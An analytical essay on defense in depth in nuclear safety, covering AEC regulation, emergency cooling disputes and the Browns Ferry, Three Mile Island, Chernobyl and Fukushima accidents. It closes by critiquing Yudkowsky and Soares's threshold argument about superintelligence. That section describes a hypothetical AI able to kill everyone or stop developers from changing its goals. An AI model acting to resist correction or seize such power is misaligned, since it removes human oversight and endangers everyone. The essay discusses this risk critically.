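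Designers need a list of possible accidents to plan the first three levels. They can't analyze every accident, so they choose a few to stand for large groups of similar ones. Level 4 exists partly because the list may be incomplete. The IAEA still gives prevention priority over the later levels, on the grounds that a plant behaves more predictably near its normal conditions than far from them. Engineers therefore know least about how the later levels will perform, even though they rely on those levels when their predictions have failed.

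### From distance to layers

The first large reactors relied heavily on distance from people for safety. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, found the earliest official outline of a layered approach in a March 1956 letter to a senator from Willard Libby, acting chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Libby wrote that safety required recognizing every accident that could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material, making such accidents very unlikely, and protecting the public by some combination of "containment and isolation". Isolation meant remote siting, so a company with a good containment building could build closer to a town.

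A year later, an AEC study of major accidents described the reactor vessel and the containment building as two further lines of defense once the core was destroyed. By 1967, Clifford Beck, a senior AEC regulator, was describing three lines of defense for the whole plant: high-quality construction, systems to stop faults from growing into accidents, and systems to limit the consequences of accidents. The five levels later extended this scheme, and the double contingency principle in fuel plants is closely related to it.

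AEC staff explained the reason for the layers in testimony prepared in 1971. They wrote that the design and the checking, however good, "must be acknowledged to be imperfect". After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an NRC task force similarly wrote that there is a limit to how effective any level of prevention can be. Neither argument depends on knowing what the imperfection is.

### What independence is worth

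Suppose a plant has three safety layers, and each fails once in every hundred times it is needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have one shared cause, such as a fire that disables all three. That cause alone makes all three layers fail together once in a thousand demands. The remaining failures coincide by chance with a probability of 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009, which adds less than one in a million. All three layers are therefore about a thousand times more likely to fail together than if their failures were independent.

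| Share of each layer's failures that disable all three | All three layers fail about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 demands |
| 0.1% | 91,000 demands |
| 1% | 9,900 demands |
| 10% | 1,000 demands |

With a shared cause this common, better components hardly help. Even if engineers eliminated every failure except those caused by the fire, the plant would still lose all three layers once in a thousand demands. A fourth layer exposed to the same fire wouldn't help either.

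Layers do help people who must rely on measurement, because each layer can be tested with far fewer trials. To be 95% confident that a single system fails less than once in a million demands, an engineer would need about three million trials without a failure. For a layer that may fail once in a hundred demands, about 300 are enough. The IAEA also notes that with several independent levels, each component needs only moderate reliability, so it fails often enough for engineers to learn its failure rate from experience.

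But testing the layers one at a time doesn't show whether they are independent. In a thousand tests, each layer would fail about ten times with or without the shared cause. To find that cause, someone has to investigate why each failure happened and whether the same thing could have disabled the other layers.

Designers can also make it less likely that one cause will disable several pieces of equipment by keeping them in separate places and using different kinds for the same job. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a ship with four engines, which is safer still if the engines are of different types. Contaminated diesel could stop four diesel engines but not a nuclear one. To choose the types, designers have to know what might stop an engine, and the IAEA lists common-cause effects among the things that are hard to quantify. Engineers who rely on layers need to know more about what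 their protections have in common, although they can know less about how an accident will begin.

### When containment depended on cooling

The AEC faced a problem of this kind in the 1960s. A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fission products in its fuel are still decaying. This decay heat is about 6 or 7% of full power at shutdown, or roughly 200 megawatts for a reactor that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the core will melt unless an emergency system quickly supplies more water.

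The AEC had treated the containment building as a final, independent line of defense (Walker 1992, *Containing the Atom*). By late 1966, when companies were ordering much larger reactors, its experts doubted that the building would survive a melted core. A task force led by William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported in October 1967 that nobody knew enough to be certain it would survive. Molten fuel might breach the building within a few hours or a few days.

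The building and the emergency cooling were therefore no longer independent. If each failed once in every 100 times it was needed, both would fail in one pipe break out of 10,000 if they were independent, but in one out of 100 if a melted core always breached the building. The building was still useful in accidents that stopped short of a large meltdown. When General Electric suggested that better cooling might justify less equipment for limiting the consequences of an accident, Beck advised the commissioners to require both the better cooling and the equipment.

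Emergency cooling could endanger another barrier, the reactor vessel. Regulators worried that cold water would crack the vessel's hot steel, and if a crack went all the way through, the water would run out. The IAEA gives sudden failure of the vessel as an example of an event for which independent levels of defense may not be feasible. Designers then have to rely on good materials, inspections and extra margin in the vessel itself.

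Reactor manufacturers thought the AEC worried too much about improbable accidents. Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry task force on safety research, objected to studying a pipe that instantly breaks in two "because things don't break that way". The AEC's own advisory committee wanted more research, since no one had tried a complete set of reactor safety systems in a major accident. The government's budget office asked why the AEC needed more money for safety research when it was already licensing reactors as safe.

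The AEC's main project was the Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT, in which researchers would drain the coolant from a small working reactor in Idaho. In 1967 they expected to start the tests with a nuclear core in 1971. By early 1970 the AEC expected the culminating tests no sooner than late 1974. Poor management by the contractor, a redesign, strict quality standards and tight budgets contributed to the delay. Meanwhile, companies kept building large reactors.

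### Ninety percent of the water

In November and December 1970, researchers at the Idaho Nuclear Corporation ran four small-scale tests to prepare for LOFT. They used an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the water escape through a break, then injected emergency water. High steam pressure kept the emergency water from reaching the core, and about 90% of that water flowed out through the break.

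The engineers' models of emergency cooling had not predicted this. The result didn't prove that a real system would fail, because the test apparatus had only one coolant loop. A commercial reactor had two to four, so some of the water might have reached the core by another path. One of the scientists said his group felt fairly sure it could flood a core, but "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have".

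The company reported in February 1971 that its preliminary analysis showed "little or no cooling" by the emergency water. On February 20, according to a court opinion in the Environmental Law Reporter (1975), the AEC adopted a design rule that required every reactor to have "abundant emergency core cooling". The aim was right, but the word "abundant" gave nobody a way to calculate how much water would reach the fuel.

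Experiments at Oak Ridge raised doubts about the fuel cladding as well. Manufacturers said the zirconium cladding would hold up if the core stayed below 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,480 Celsius). The Oak Ridge researchers found it became brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, or after 35 minutes at 1,950. Brittle cladding can shatter, and if the core then collapses, water can't circulate through it. The cladding also swelled more than industry tests had indicated, which could narrow the channels between the fuel rods.

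Walker writes that the AEC tried to keep these results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, until the *Washington Post* reported the Idaho tests in May 1971. An internal task force under Stephen Hanauer could not agree on how far to trust the computer programs. Most of its members thought the designs were generally conservative, while others called the programs unproven on key points.

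The AEC issued interim rules in June without waiting for new experiments. The rules required that, after a pipe break, the cladding get no hotter than 2,300 degrees and no more than 1% of it react with water or steam. Manufacturers also had to assume that any emergency water injected while the coolant was still rushing out would be lost. That water was a quarter to a third of the total supply.

### The hearings and the conservative rules

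Critics of the interim rules forced the AEC to defend them at public hearings, which ran from January 1972 to July 1973. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) quotes one critic, Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who testified that he was astonished by how many scientists at the government's own laboratories disagreed with its official position. These scientists, who doubted the cooling systems, worked for the same agency that was licensing the reactors and promoting nuclear power.

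The AEC's final rules, announced in December 1973, lowered the temperature limit for the cladding to 2,200 degrees and required companies to use specific pessimistic assumptions in their calculations. For example, companies had to assume 20% more decay heat than the standard values of the time. For the reactor that produces 200 megawatts just after shutdown, they would have to show that the emergency system could handle 240.

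This is a familiar kind of empirical margin, which protects against a wrong value for a quantity that everyone knows matters. It would have done little about the problem in the Idaho tests, because a core that gets a tenth of its emergency water is in danger whether it produces 200 or 240 megawatts of heat. The AEC covered that problem with a separate assumption about lost water, which it could write only because the experimenters had seen the water miss the core.

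The rules were a reasonable response to poor knowledge, since they let regulators set a limit without settling every scientific dispute. But the regulators still had to know which direction of error was dangerous for each assumption. More decay heat always makes a core harder to cool, so assuming too much of it is safe. It is harder to choose a cautious assumption for a process like steam pushing back water, which can work differently in a small model and a large reactor.

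### Best estimates

The NRC, which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, wanted its research to make the margins "well defined and quantified". LOFT finally ran its first loss-of-coolant test with a nuclear core in December 1978, and the cladding stayed well below the 2,200-degree limit. Over the following years, experiments of various sizes showed that the 1973 method generally overestimated how hot the fuel would get.

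In 1988 the NRC began letting companies instead calculate the most realistic temperature, estimate the uncertainty, and show that the plant would very probably stay within the limits. The NRC's guidance treats a 95% probability as high enough.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 1973 method gives a peak temperature of 2,150 degrees, only 50 below the limit. A realistic calculation gives 1,600, and uncertainties in decay heat, water flow and other quantities could raise this to 1,900 at the 95% level. A company using the realistic calculation can show a margin of 300 degrees and may be able to run its reactor at higher power. It can remove some of the pessimism from the calculation because researchers have measured the uncertainties that the pessimism was meant to cover.

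The 300-degree uncertainty in this example covers only processes in the model. A realistic calculation from 1969 with carefully stated uncertainties would have given false confidence, because nobody would have included steam that blocked nearly all the water. The best-estimate method was defensible in 1988 because researchers had tested the whole sequence, from the pipe break to the reflooding of the core, at several scales.

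### Layers by principle or by calculation

By the 1990s, engineers could estimate the risk from a whole plant with a probabilistic risk assessment. In such an assessment, they list the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each and add up the probabilities. This raised the question of whether a plant still needed a layer of defense if the calculated risk was acceptable without it.

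A paper by Sorensen, Apostolakis, Kress and Powers in the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999) distinguishes two answers. In what they call the structuralist view, regulators keep asking "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?" and require further protection however unlikely the failure seems. In the rationalist view, engineers set numerical limits on risk, analyze the plant as thoroughly as they can, and then add protection to make up for the remaining uncertainties and gaps.

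Structuralists and rationalists both allow for ignorance, but structuralists do so before making any calculation. Rationalists do so afterward, which requires some idea of how much they don't know.

Containment shows the practical difference. The committee uses a limit of one large, early release of radioactive material in 100,000 years of reactor operation. A reactor whose core melts once in 10,000 years needs a containment building that prevents such a release in at least nine melts out of ten. If the designers of a new reactor calculate one core melt in a million years, that reactor meets the limit ten times over without any containment.

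A structuralist would require the building anyway. A rationalist might leave it out, which the committee acknowledges is conceivable. But a careful rationalist would ask how reliable the one-in-a-million figure is, because the reactor needs the building if the true rate could plausibly be one in 10,000.

Both methods have had gaps. Structuralist regulators had overlooked accidents in which high-pressure reactor coolant breaks into a low-pressure pipe that leads outside the containment building, so that the release bypasses the building. Analysts found these accidents through risk assessment. But the risk assessments of 1999 covered fires and left out smoke damage to equipment. The committee's remedy was to install smoke barriers without waiting for a calculation.

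Sorensen and his colleagues recommended the structuralist view for the main lines of defense and the rationalist view for details. They expected the rationalist view to become the better foundation once the models covered most of the important phenomena. They admitted that neither view gives a reliable way to tell when a plant has enough protection, and that in the end knowledgeable people have to discuss the risks and agree.

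Their compromise makes sense given the record at Hanford and in Idaho. Engineers have seen thousands of pumps fail, so calculation is a good way to judge whether a second pump is worth its cost. But it is a poor reason to remove a whole line of defense, which is valuable mainly because it protects against accidents the calculation leaves out.

### Should regulators relax the margins?

NRC guidance from 1998 allows companies to use risk calculations to justify changes to a plant if the changes are consistent with defense in depth. In May 2025, companies could still analyze emergency cooling with either the pessimistic method of 1973 or best estimates. That month, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and speed up licensing. The order required the NRC to adopt thresholds, based on data where possible, to focus safety assessments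 on credible and realistic risks. It set a deadline of November 2026 for the final rules.

The case for relaxing some margins predates the order. Requirements that do little for safety still take up money and attention, and in 1999 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complained that "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" had blocked changes that risk analysis supported. Such appeals had delayed rules for digital control systems, for example. The committee's members noted that regulators acted faster when an analysis revealed a weakness than when it showed that a requirement was unnecessary.

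Dana Powers, one of the paper's four authors, also argued against imposing defense in depth generally on companies that handle nuclear materials outside reactors, according to an NRC meeting record. His reasons were that, in many of their activities, the worst consequences are easy to bound, operating experience is plentiful, severe accidents develop slowly and the physical uncertainties are modest.

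Supporters of small reactors can use part of this argument, since a smaller core contains less radioactive material and produces less decay heat. But a new design has little operating experience, and its designers may not yet know which phenomena matter. A 2024 IAEA addendum on small modular reactors states that defense in depth applies to every type of nuclear installation. Regulators who consider only "credible" accidents depend on someone's judgment of what is credible. Rockwell had a plausible reason for not studying sudden pipe breaks, but the tests he thought unnecessary revealed a gap in the models.

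The best reason to relax a margin is therefore an experiment that measures what the margin was meant to cover, as with decay heat. A low calculated probability is weaker evidence, especially if regulators use it to excuse several weaknesses at once. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Plato’s Perspective on Nuclear Power Plant Problems* describes how the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio keep running with two known safety problems. For each problem, the NRC reasoned that an accident involving it was unlikely or that a backup system would probably cope. Either decision would have been sound if the plant had had no other problem, but with both, the remaining layers of defense were weaker than each decision assumed.

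## Why did serious accidents get through the layers?

Neither of the two problems at Davis-Besse led to an accident, but four other plants did have accidents: Browns Ferry in Alabama, where cables caught fire (1975); Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979); Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986); and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011). In each case one cause disabled several protections, and somebody had seen at least part of the problem beforehand.

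### Browns Ferry: a candle under the control room

On March 22, 1975, workers at Browns Ferry were sealing a hole where cables passed through a wall into the reactor building. They held a candle near the temporary seal to check for air leaks. According to the NRC, the sealing material was highly combustible, and it caught fire.

The plant had two sets of emergency equipment, so that either could cool the core if the other failed. But the engineers had not fully separated the cables that the pumps needed, and cables for both sets ran through the area that burned. Nuclear Engineering International describes control panel lights giving false indications while circuits in both sets failed. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, writes that the fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling and most of Unit 2's.

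The operators saved the core of Unit 1 with an improvised arrangement. They shut the reactor down, then opened relief valves to lower the pressure until a condensate booster pump, part of the ordinary plant, could push water in. By then the water above the fuel had dropped from about 16 feet to about 4. According to an NRC reconstruction, the relief valves later failed closed, cutting off this supply until the crew repaired them.

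Existing physics was enough to foresee the Browns Ferry fire. Crews had already put out small fires in the seals, one of them two days earlier. But the people who listed possible accidents had given fire little attention. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues note in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2016) that even the government's Reactor Safety Study, which came out later in 1975, included only a cursory analysis of the fire. Afterward, analysts built detailed models of plant fires, and the NRC wrote new fire rules.

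### Three Mile Island: a valve, a light and a water gauge

The accident at Three Mile Island's Unit 2 began with a routine fault on March 28, 1979. *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023) describes how a pump failure left nothing to carry heat away from the reactor's cooling water. The pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let off steam, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

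A light on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. But the light only showed whether the valve was receiving the electric current that opened it, and the valve had stayed open after the current stopped.

The operators also misjudged how much water was in the reactor. They had no gauge for the water in the reactor vessel, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that controls the system's pressure. The stuck valve was at the top of this tank. As steam escaped, the pressure fell and water began to boil elsewhere in the system. The new steam pushed water up into the tank, so the gauge showed a rising level while the reactor was losing water. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill, because without its cushion of steam they would lose control of the pressure, so they cut back the emergency pumps, which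 had started automatically and were working properly.

The operators mistakenly believed the system had too much water, so they neither closed off the leak nor replaced the lost water. Two protections failed because of that one belief, and about half the core melted. The operators had some time to recover, since Siu and colleagues cite an estimate that the fuel began to melt about 40 minutes after it was first uncovered. But more time would not have helped while they still believed there was too much water.

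The same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose as the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps, according to the October 1979 report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. Nothing serious followed, because Davis-Besse was running at only 9% power and the crew closed a second valve behind the stuck one after about 20 minutes.

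Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated, but neither told other plants what their operators should do. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at the company warned that operators needed more precise instructions. The President's Commission found that his warning could have prevented the accident but "fell between the cracks". Relief valves of this kind had stuck open nine times at the company's plants, and the company had not told its customers. None of those failures led to a disaster, so the valve may have looked like a nuisance. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review by the US Congress's auditors, found that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies but had thought most of them unimportant.

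The containment building at Three Mile Island held. Hot fuel cladding had reacted with steam to make hydrogen, which burned inside the building and raised the pressure to about 28 pounds per square inch. The designers had made the building strong enough for roughly twice that pressure in case a large pipe broke and released steam, so their margin also covered a hydrogen burn they had not planned for. About 20 tons of molten material ran to the bottom of the reactor vessel, but the vessel held, so the accident did not settle whether a containment building can survive a core that melts through the vessel, a question the AEC's experts had raised in 1967.

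### Chernobyl: a shutdown system that added power

The operators at Chernobyl's Unit 4 were testing a safety measure. They wanted to know whether a turbine slowing down after a loss of power could run the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over.

The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which graphite is the moderator, slowing the neutrons, and water boils in tubes around the fuel. Steam shut BORAX-I down because its moderator was water, but the water in an RBMK mainly absorbs neutrons. Steam is much less dense than water and absorbs fewer neutrons, so more steam raises k. More power then makes more steam, which raises k again. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, where "void" means steam bubbles.

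Soviet physicists had measured the void effect since 1973, when the first RBMK started up near Leningrad. IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which reprints a Soviet commission's findings, reports that the effect was slightly negative in a new core, which contained extra absorbers. As the fuel aged and operators removed the absorbers, the effect rose to about five times the step from critical to prompt critical. The designers had calculated that boiling would add at most two such steps, and that a complete loss of water would shut the reactor down. Nobody properly investigated the discrepancy. The designers had accepted a positive void coefficient to get more energy out of each load of fuel.

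On April 25, 1986, the crew at Chernobyl held the reactor at half power for about 11 hours. When they lowered it further, the power fell to 30 megawatts of heat. Full power was 3,200 megawatts, and the test was planned for 700. Xenon was building up in the core and absorbing neutrons, so the operators pulled out nearly all the control rods to get back to even 200 megawatts. Soviet measurements and calculations of the void coefficient stopped at half power, so nobody had studied the range in which the reactor was now running.

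The rods were also flawed. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod to keep water out of the channel when the rod was up. When the rod was fully withdrawn, this graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water beneath it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so k rose there before the absorber arrived. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. Later Soviet calculations showed that if the rods still in the core were equivalent to only seven fully inserted ones, an emergency shutdown would add to k for its first eight seconds. The crew probably had close to that number left.

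At 1:23:40 a.m. on April 26, an operator pressed the shutdown button. Alarms for rapidly rising power came on three seconds later, according to the timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. Soviet experts calculated that the power reached 100 times its normal maximum within four seconds. The enclosure around the core could withstand the steam from two burst fuel channels. Many more burst, and the steam lifted the reactor's cover and tore the remaining channels apart.

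The layers failed together largely because the control rods did so many jobs. Operators used them to set the power and to even it out across a core nearly 12 meters wide. The rods also kept the void coefficient within bounds and provided the emergency shutdown. Pulling them out to compensate for the xenon weakened several protections at once, and the crew knew about only some of these effects. The emergency response was the only layer that worked. Firefighters kept the fire from destroying Unit 3 next door, and none of the 135,000 evacuees showed symptoms of acute radiation sickness. However, 31 plant workers and responders had died by that September.

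### What changed between the 1986 and 1992 accounts

Physicists had seen the rod effect in late 1983, while starting up Chernobyl's Unit 4 and a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania. It looked small, at most about 3% of the step to prompt critical, according to a letter of unclear authorship translated by the website Forgotten Chernobyl. But the physicists had moved only a few rods at a time, or at most the 24 emergency rods, whereas in 1986 nearly all 211 rods started down together.

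The institute that supervised the science warned that the effect could be extremely dangerous and that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The chief design engineer told the other plants about it and proposed a limit on how many rods operators could fully withdraw. The plants never adopted the limit, and he made none of the promised design changes. The IAEA judged that people widely believed the conditions for a serious effect would never occur. The operators knew they had to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but thought this was to balance the power. The computer that calculated this number took 10 to 15 minutes and was about 50 meters from the controls.

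Four months after the accident, Soviet experts presented their explanation in Vienna without mentioning the rod effect. IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) praised their openness and largely accepted their view that operators had caused the accident by breaking rules. Western analysts then found it hard to reproduce the surge in power from the void effect alone, and proposed that the rods had added to it. Soviet experts acknowledged this in 1987. By 1992 the IAEA's safety advisory group had revised several of its charges against the operators:

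| Charge in 1986 | Position in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, against the rules | No such rule existed |
| They switched off the emergency cooling, against procedures | The chief engineer could authorize this and had done so; it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures called for blocking it at low power, and it might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
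| They left too few rods in the core | True, but this was dangerous for reasons nobody had explained to them |

The advisory group still called the operators' decisions badly mistaken, above all the decision to go ahead at 200 megawatts when they couldn't reach 700. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, replied in Nuclear Engineering International that if a reactor can explode under conditions its operators can't avoid, the only answer is to prohibit its operation. He had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but the changes made after the accident support his argument. Less than six weeks after it, the Soviet authorities announced extra absorbers and new limits on the rods, and engineers later built a shutdown system that worked in 2.5 seconds.

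The trigger for the surge is still uncertain. The slowing pumps may have caused enough boiling to start it before anyone pressed the button. The advisory group thought the trigger mattered little, since either flaw could have destroyed the reactor.

### Fukushima Daiichi: thirteen generators and one flood

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the power grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and TEPCO, the plant's owner, reports that the emergency diesel generators started as they should. About 46 minutes after the earthquake, the first of several tsunami waves arrived. The site's defenses could withstand 5.7 meters of water, and the largest waves were over 14 meters high.

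The Fukushima Daiichi plant had 13 diesel generators, and the tsunami left it with one. Seawater flooded most of the generators, the pumps that cooled them, and the switchboards that distributed their power. In some units it also reached the batteries that ran the instruments. Without power to cool them, the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted. Their containments leaked, and hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings.

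The generator that kept running, at Unit 6, was cooled by air, so it did not need the seawater pumps, and it stood on higher ground. The crew used it to save Units 5 and 6. Two other air-cooled generators also survived, but they could not supply power because their switchboards had flooded. Using a different type of generator protected the plant only where the rest of the circuit also stayed dry.

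In 2008, TEPCO calculated that a tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi site could reach about 15.7 meters, and its managers responded by asking for more study. World Nuclear Association's *Fukushima Daiichi Accident* dates the evidence for a tsunami of that height to some 18 years before the disaster, which is probably too early for so precise a figure. *Japan Failed to Heed Warnings About Tsunami Risk at Nuclear Plants* (Inside Climate News, 2011) accuses the company of ignoring its own scientists.

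TEPCO had a fair reason to hesitate before building an enormous seawall. The calculation assumed that a great earthquake could strike off Fukushima, but no record showed one of that kind there, and seismologists disagreed about whether it could happen. This uncertainty was a weak reason to leave the backup generators where they were or the lower parts of the buildings unsealed. The World Nuclear Association lists moving the generators and sealing the buildings among the measures that Japan's regulator could have required but did not.

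### Calculated and observed accident rates

The Reactor Safety Study, published by the NRC in 1975, was the first full attempt to calculate how often such accidents would happen. It estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, so at that rate the expected number of core melts was about 0.75.

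There were more, but the number depends on what one counts. Siu and colleagues collected several estimates of the rate of core damage, which is a slightly milder condition than melting:

| Accidents counted | Number | One accident in about |
|---|---|---|
| All reactors with core damage that had ever supplied a grid | 11 | 1,300 reactor-years |
| The same, without doubtful cases | 6 | 2,600 reactor-years |
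| Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima | 4 | 3,600 reactor-years |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as a single accident | 3 | 5,000 reactor-years |
| Three Mile Island, in US experience only | 1 | 3,800 reactor-years |

If the true rate were one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be about 4%. If the three Fukushima reactors are counted separately, the total is five, and the chance of at least that many falls to 0.1%. But one tsunami destroyed all three, so those accidents were not independent, and the 0.1% figure overstates the evidence against the calculation. The American record is even weaker evidence, because at the same rate the chance of at least one accident by now was about one in six.

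Analysts can learn more from the record by including near misses. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, reviewed the reports American plants filed from 1969 to 1979 and estimated how close each event had come to damaging a core. An NRC summary gives the resulting rate of severe core damage as between one in 590 and one in 220 reactor-years, at least 30 times the 1975 estimate. Three events contributed most to that rate: Three Mile Island, a loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California, and a cable fire. The result was controversial, and it depended partly on the same kind of modeling it was used to check.

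Siu and colleagues, writing for the NRC, object to any rate that pools the world's reactors, because pooling treats a Soviet RBMK and an American plant as interchangeable and ignores the changes engineers made after each accident. Calculated rates for individual American plants now range from one core-damage accident in 250,000 reactor-years to one in 10,000, with a median of about one in 20,000. Rose and Sweeting, by contrast, found one core melt in about 3,700 reactor-years and few or no signs that the industry was learning from its accidents. To get a larger sample, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) uses a database with more than three times as many accidents as the official international scale provides, although most of these were much less severe than a core melt.

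Siu and colleagues are right that a worldwide average is a poor guide to a particular plant. But their objection also makes the calculations hard to test, because if every accident leads to changes that make the old record irrelevant, experience can never count against the current estimate. Designers of new reactors also claim rates as low as one accident in 25 million reactor-years, which no foreseeable operating record could confirm. The most useful check is whether the analysts had listed the kind of accident that happened. By that standard, the 1975 study did badly on fire but well on Three Mile Island, since it had identified small leaks and operator errors as major risks.

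### Missing theory or unused knowledge?

A lack of theory contributed most at Chernobyl. Soviet engineers had no adequate computer model of how power moved around such a large core until shortly before the accident, and they had no data for the conditions of the test. At Fukushima, nobody could say how likely a great tsunami was in the plant's lifetime. Engineers already understood the physics involved at Browns Ferry, where foam burned, and at Three Mile Island, where water boiled.

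The operators at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had not been told about dangers that others had already described, and they had to make decisions about them within minutes or hours. Better communication would have helped less with the Soviet chief designer or TEPCO's managers, who had received the warnings but put off acting on them because the danger seemed remote and their reactors were running.

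Hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators search the files for warnings after an accident, but nobody looks for the ones that weren't followed by an accident. A company that treated every memo as urgent would never run a reactor. But the engineer at Babcock & Wilcox was only asking for clearer instructions, and the Soviet designer's limit would have reduced operators' flexibility somewhat. The company and the ministry could have decided that these precautions were worth taking without being sure that the danger was real.

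## What does the argument about AI take from this history?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares discuss superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost any mental task. They expect it to kill everyone if anyone builds it with methods like today's. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Their book mentions Chernobyl among the dangers that people played down until it was too late. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, they use Fermi's pile, a reactor that gave no trouble, to show what people would need to know to build a superintelligence safely.

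### The argument, step by step

Their argument has four premises:

1. A process can be harmless on one side of a threshold and ruinous on the other. With k below one, a pile is a heap of warm bricks. With k above one, its radioactivity climbs and keeps climbing.
2. Trials below the threshold do not by themselves reveal it, because a pile past that point behaves unlike any of the smaller heaps before it.
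3. Fermi passed the threshold safely because he could predict what would happen.
4. AI developers have no comparable theory.

If all four are true, developers who make AI more powerful to see what happens are stacking bricks without a Fermi.

The book calls the two sides of the AI threshold Before and After. Before, an AI can't kill everyone or stop its developers from changing its goals. After, it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers have to align the AI (give it the goals they intend) while it is still weak. The alignment then has to hold under conditions in which nobody could safely test it.

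They also answer people who would wait to stop until scientists agree on where the threshold is. In an invented dialogue, Simplicio keeps stacking warm bricks because the experts can't agree on how many are dangerous. Salviati replies that the disagreement shows the experts don't yet understand the bricks, which is a reason to stop.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that Fermi was being fully responsible. They write that he could have been wrong, and cite Castle Bravo, where competent people missed a reaction. If some unknown effect had raised k from 1.0006 to 1.02 as the neutrons multiplied, they say, there would now be a "Chicago Exclusion Zone". They think the risk may still have been worth taking in wartime, since the pile could not have wiped out humanity.

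The physics supports this concession, because if k had jumped to 1.02, the reaction would have grown too fast for the safety rods to stop it. Unexpected effects did raise k later, at EBR-I and Chernobyl, though xenon happened to lower it.

### Do trials below a threshold reveal it?

Whether small trials reveal a threshold depends on what the experimenter already knows. Fermi could find the critical point from readings below it only because he knew which quantity to plot. Trials and a little theory were enough together in Chicago, but neither would have been enough alone, so the premise needs the words "by themselves".

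Later reactors are better evidence for the premise. Low-power runs could not have revealed xenon poisoning, and the earlier tests of BORAX-I left its crew unprepared for the last one. But these cases show the limits of theory as well as trials. Wheeler suspected that fission products might absorb neutrons but couldn't predict how strongly. Untermyer was right that steam would shut BORAX-I down, but that didn't prepare the crew for the last test. An incomplete theory can fail at the same point as the trials, when a process that was too weak to notice becomes strong.

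### How exact was Fermi's theory?

Yudkowsky and Soares write that the pile's behavior was "predicted correctly, understood in detail in advance". This is true of the form of the law, since Fermi knew that the reaction would grow exponentially. He also said beforehand which movement of the control rod would start that growth.

His numbers were much less exact. His figure for neutrons per fission and the critical size he forecast from the test piles were both off. He used theory mainly to decide what to measure, and he made up for the errors with measurements on whole assemblies.

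Yudkowsky and Soares give the margin before prompt criticality as 0.65%, which is the modern value. The physicists of 1942 thought the margin was about 50% larger. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, a reactor that goes 0.65% further would also "explode", but at that point the power in a pile like Fermi's would still have grown slowly enough for the safety rods to act. The bomb comparison fits a ball of plutonium better, though even there the metal usually expands and ends the burst.

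Some smaller details of the story are doubtful too. The 16,000-fold rise depends on a doubling time and a duration that Fermi's report doesn't support. Yudkowsky and Soares also write as if heat had slowed the reaction in the smaller piles and stabilized them. Those piles leveled off because their k was below one, and they produced far too little heat for temperature to matter.

This lowers the standard that AI developers would have to meet, but it doesn't defeat the argument. Fermi had a law that connected small piles to large ones and a quantity he could measure for early warning, even though he had no precise model of everything in the pile.

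### Was it understanding or "safety theater"?

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that understanding, rather than "safety theater", averted disaster. They use "safety theater" to mean inspectors, rulebooks, committees and credentials for the people stacking the bricks. They are right that the pile had almost none of these.

But the pile had plenty of real protection, including automatic safety rods and a crew with cadmium solution. The tale mentions little of this beyond a plank with a cadmium sheet nailed to it. According to the instrument group, the builders added these protections because they knew so little about the pile at first.

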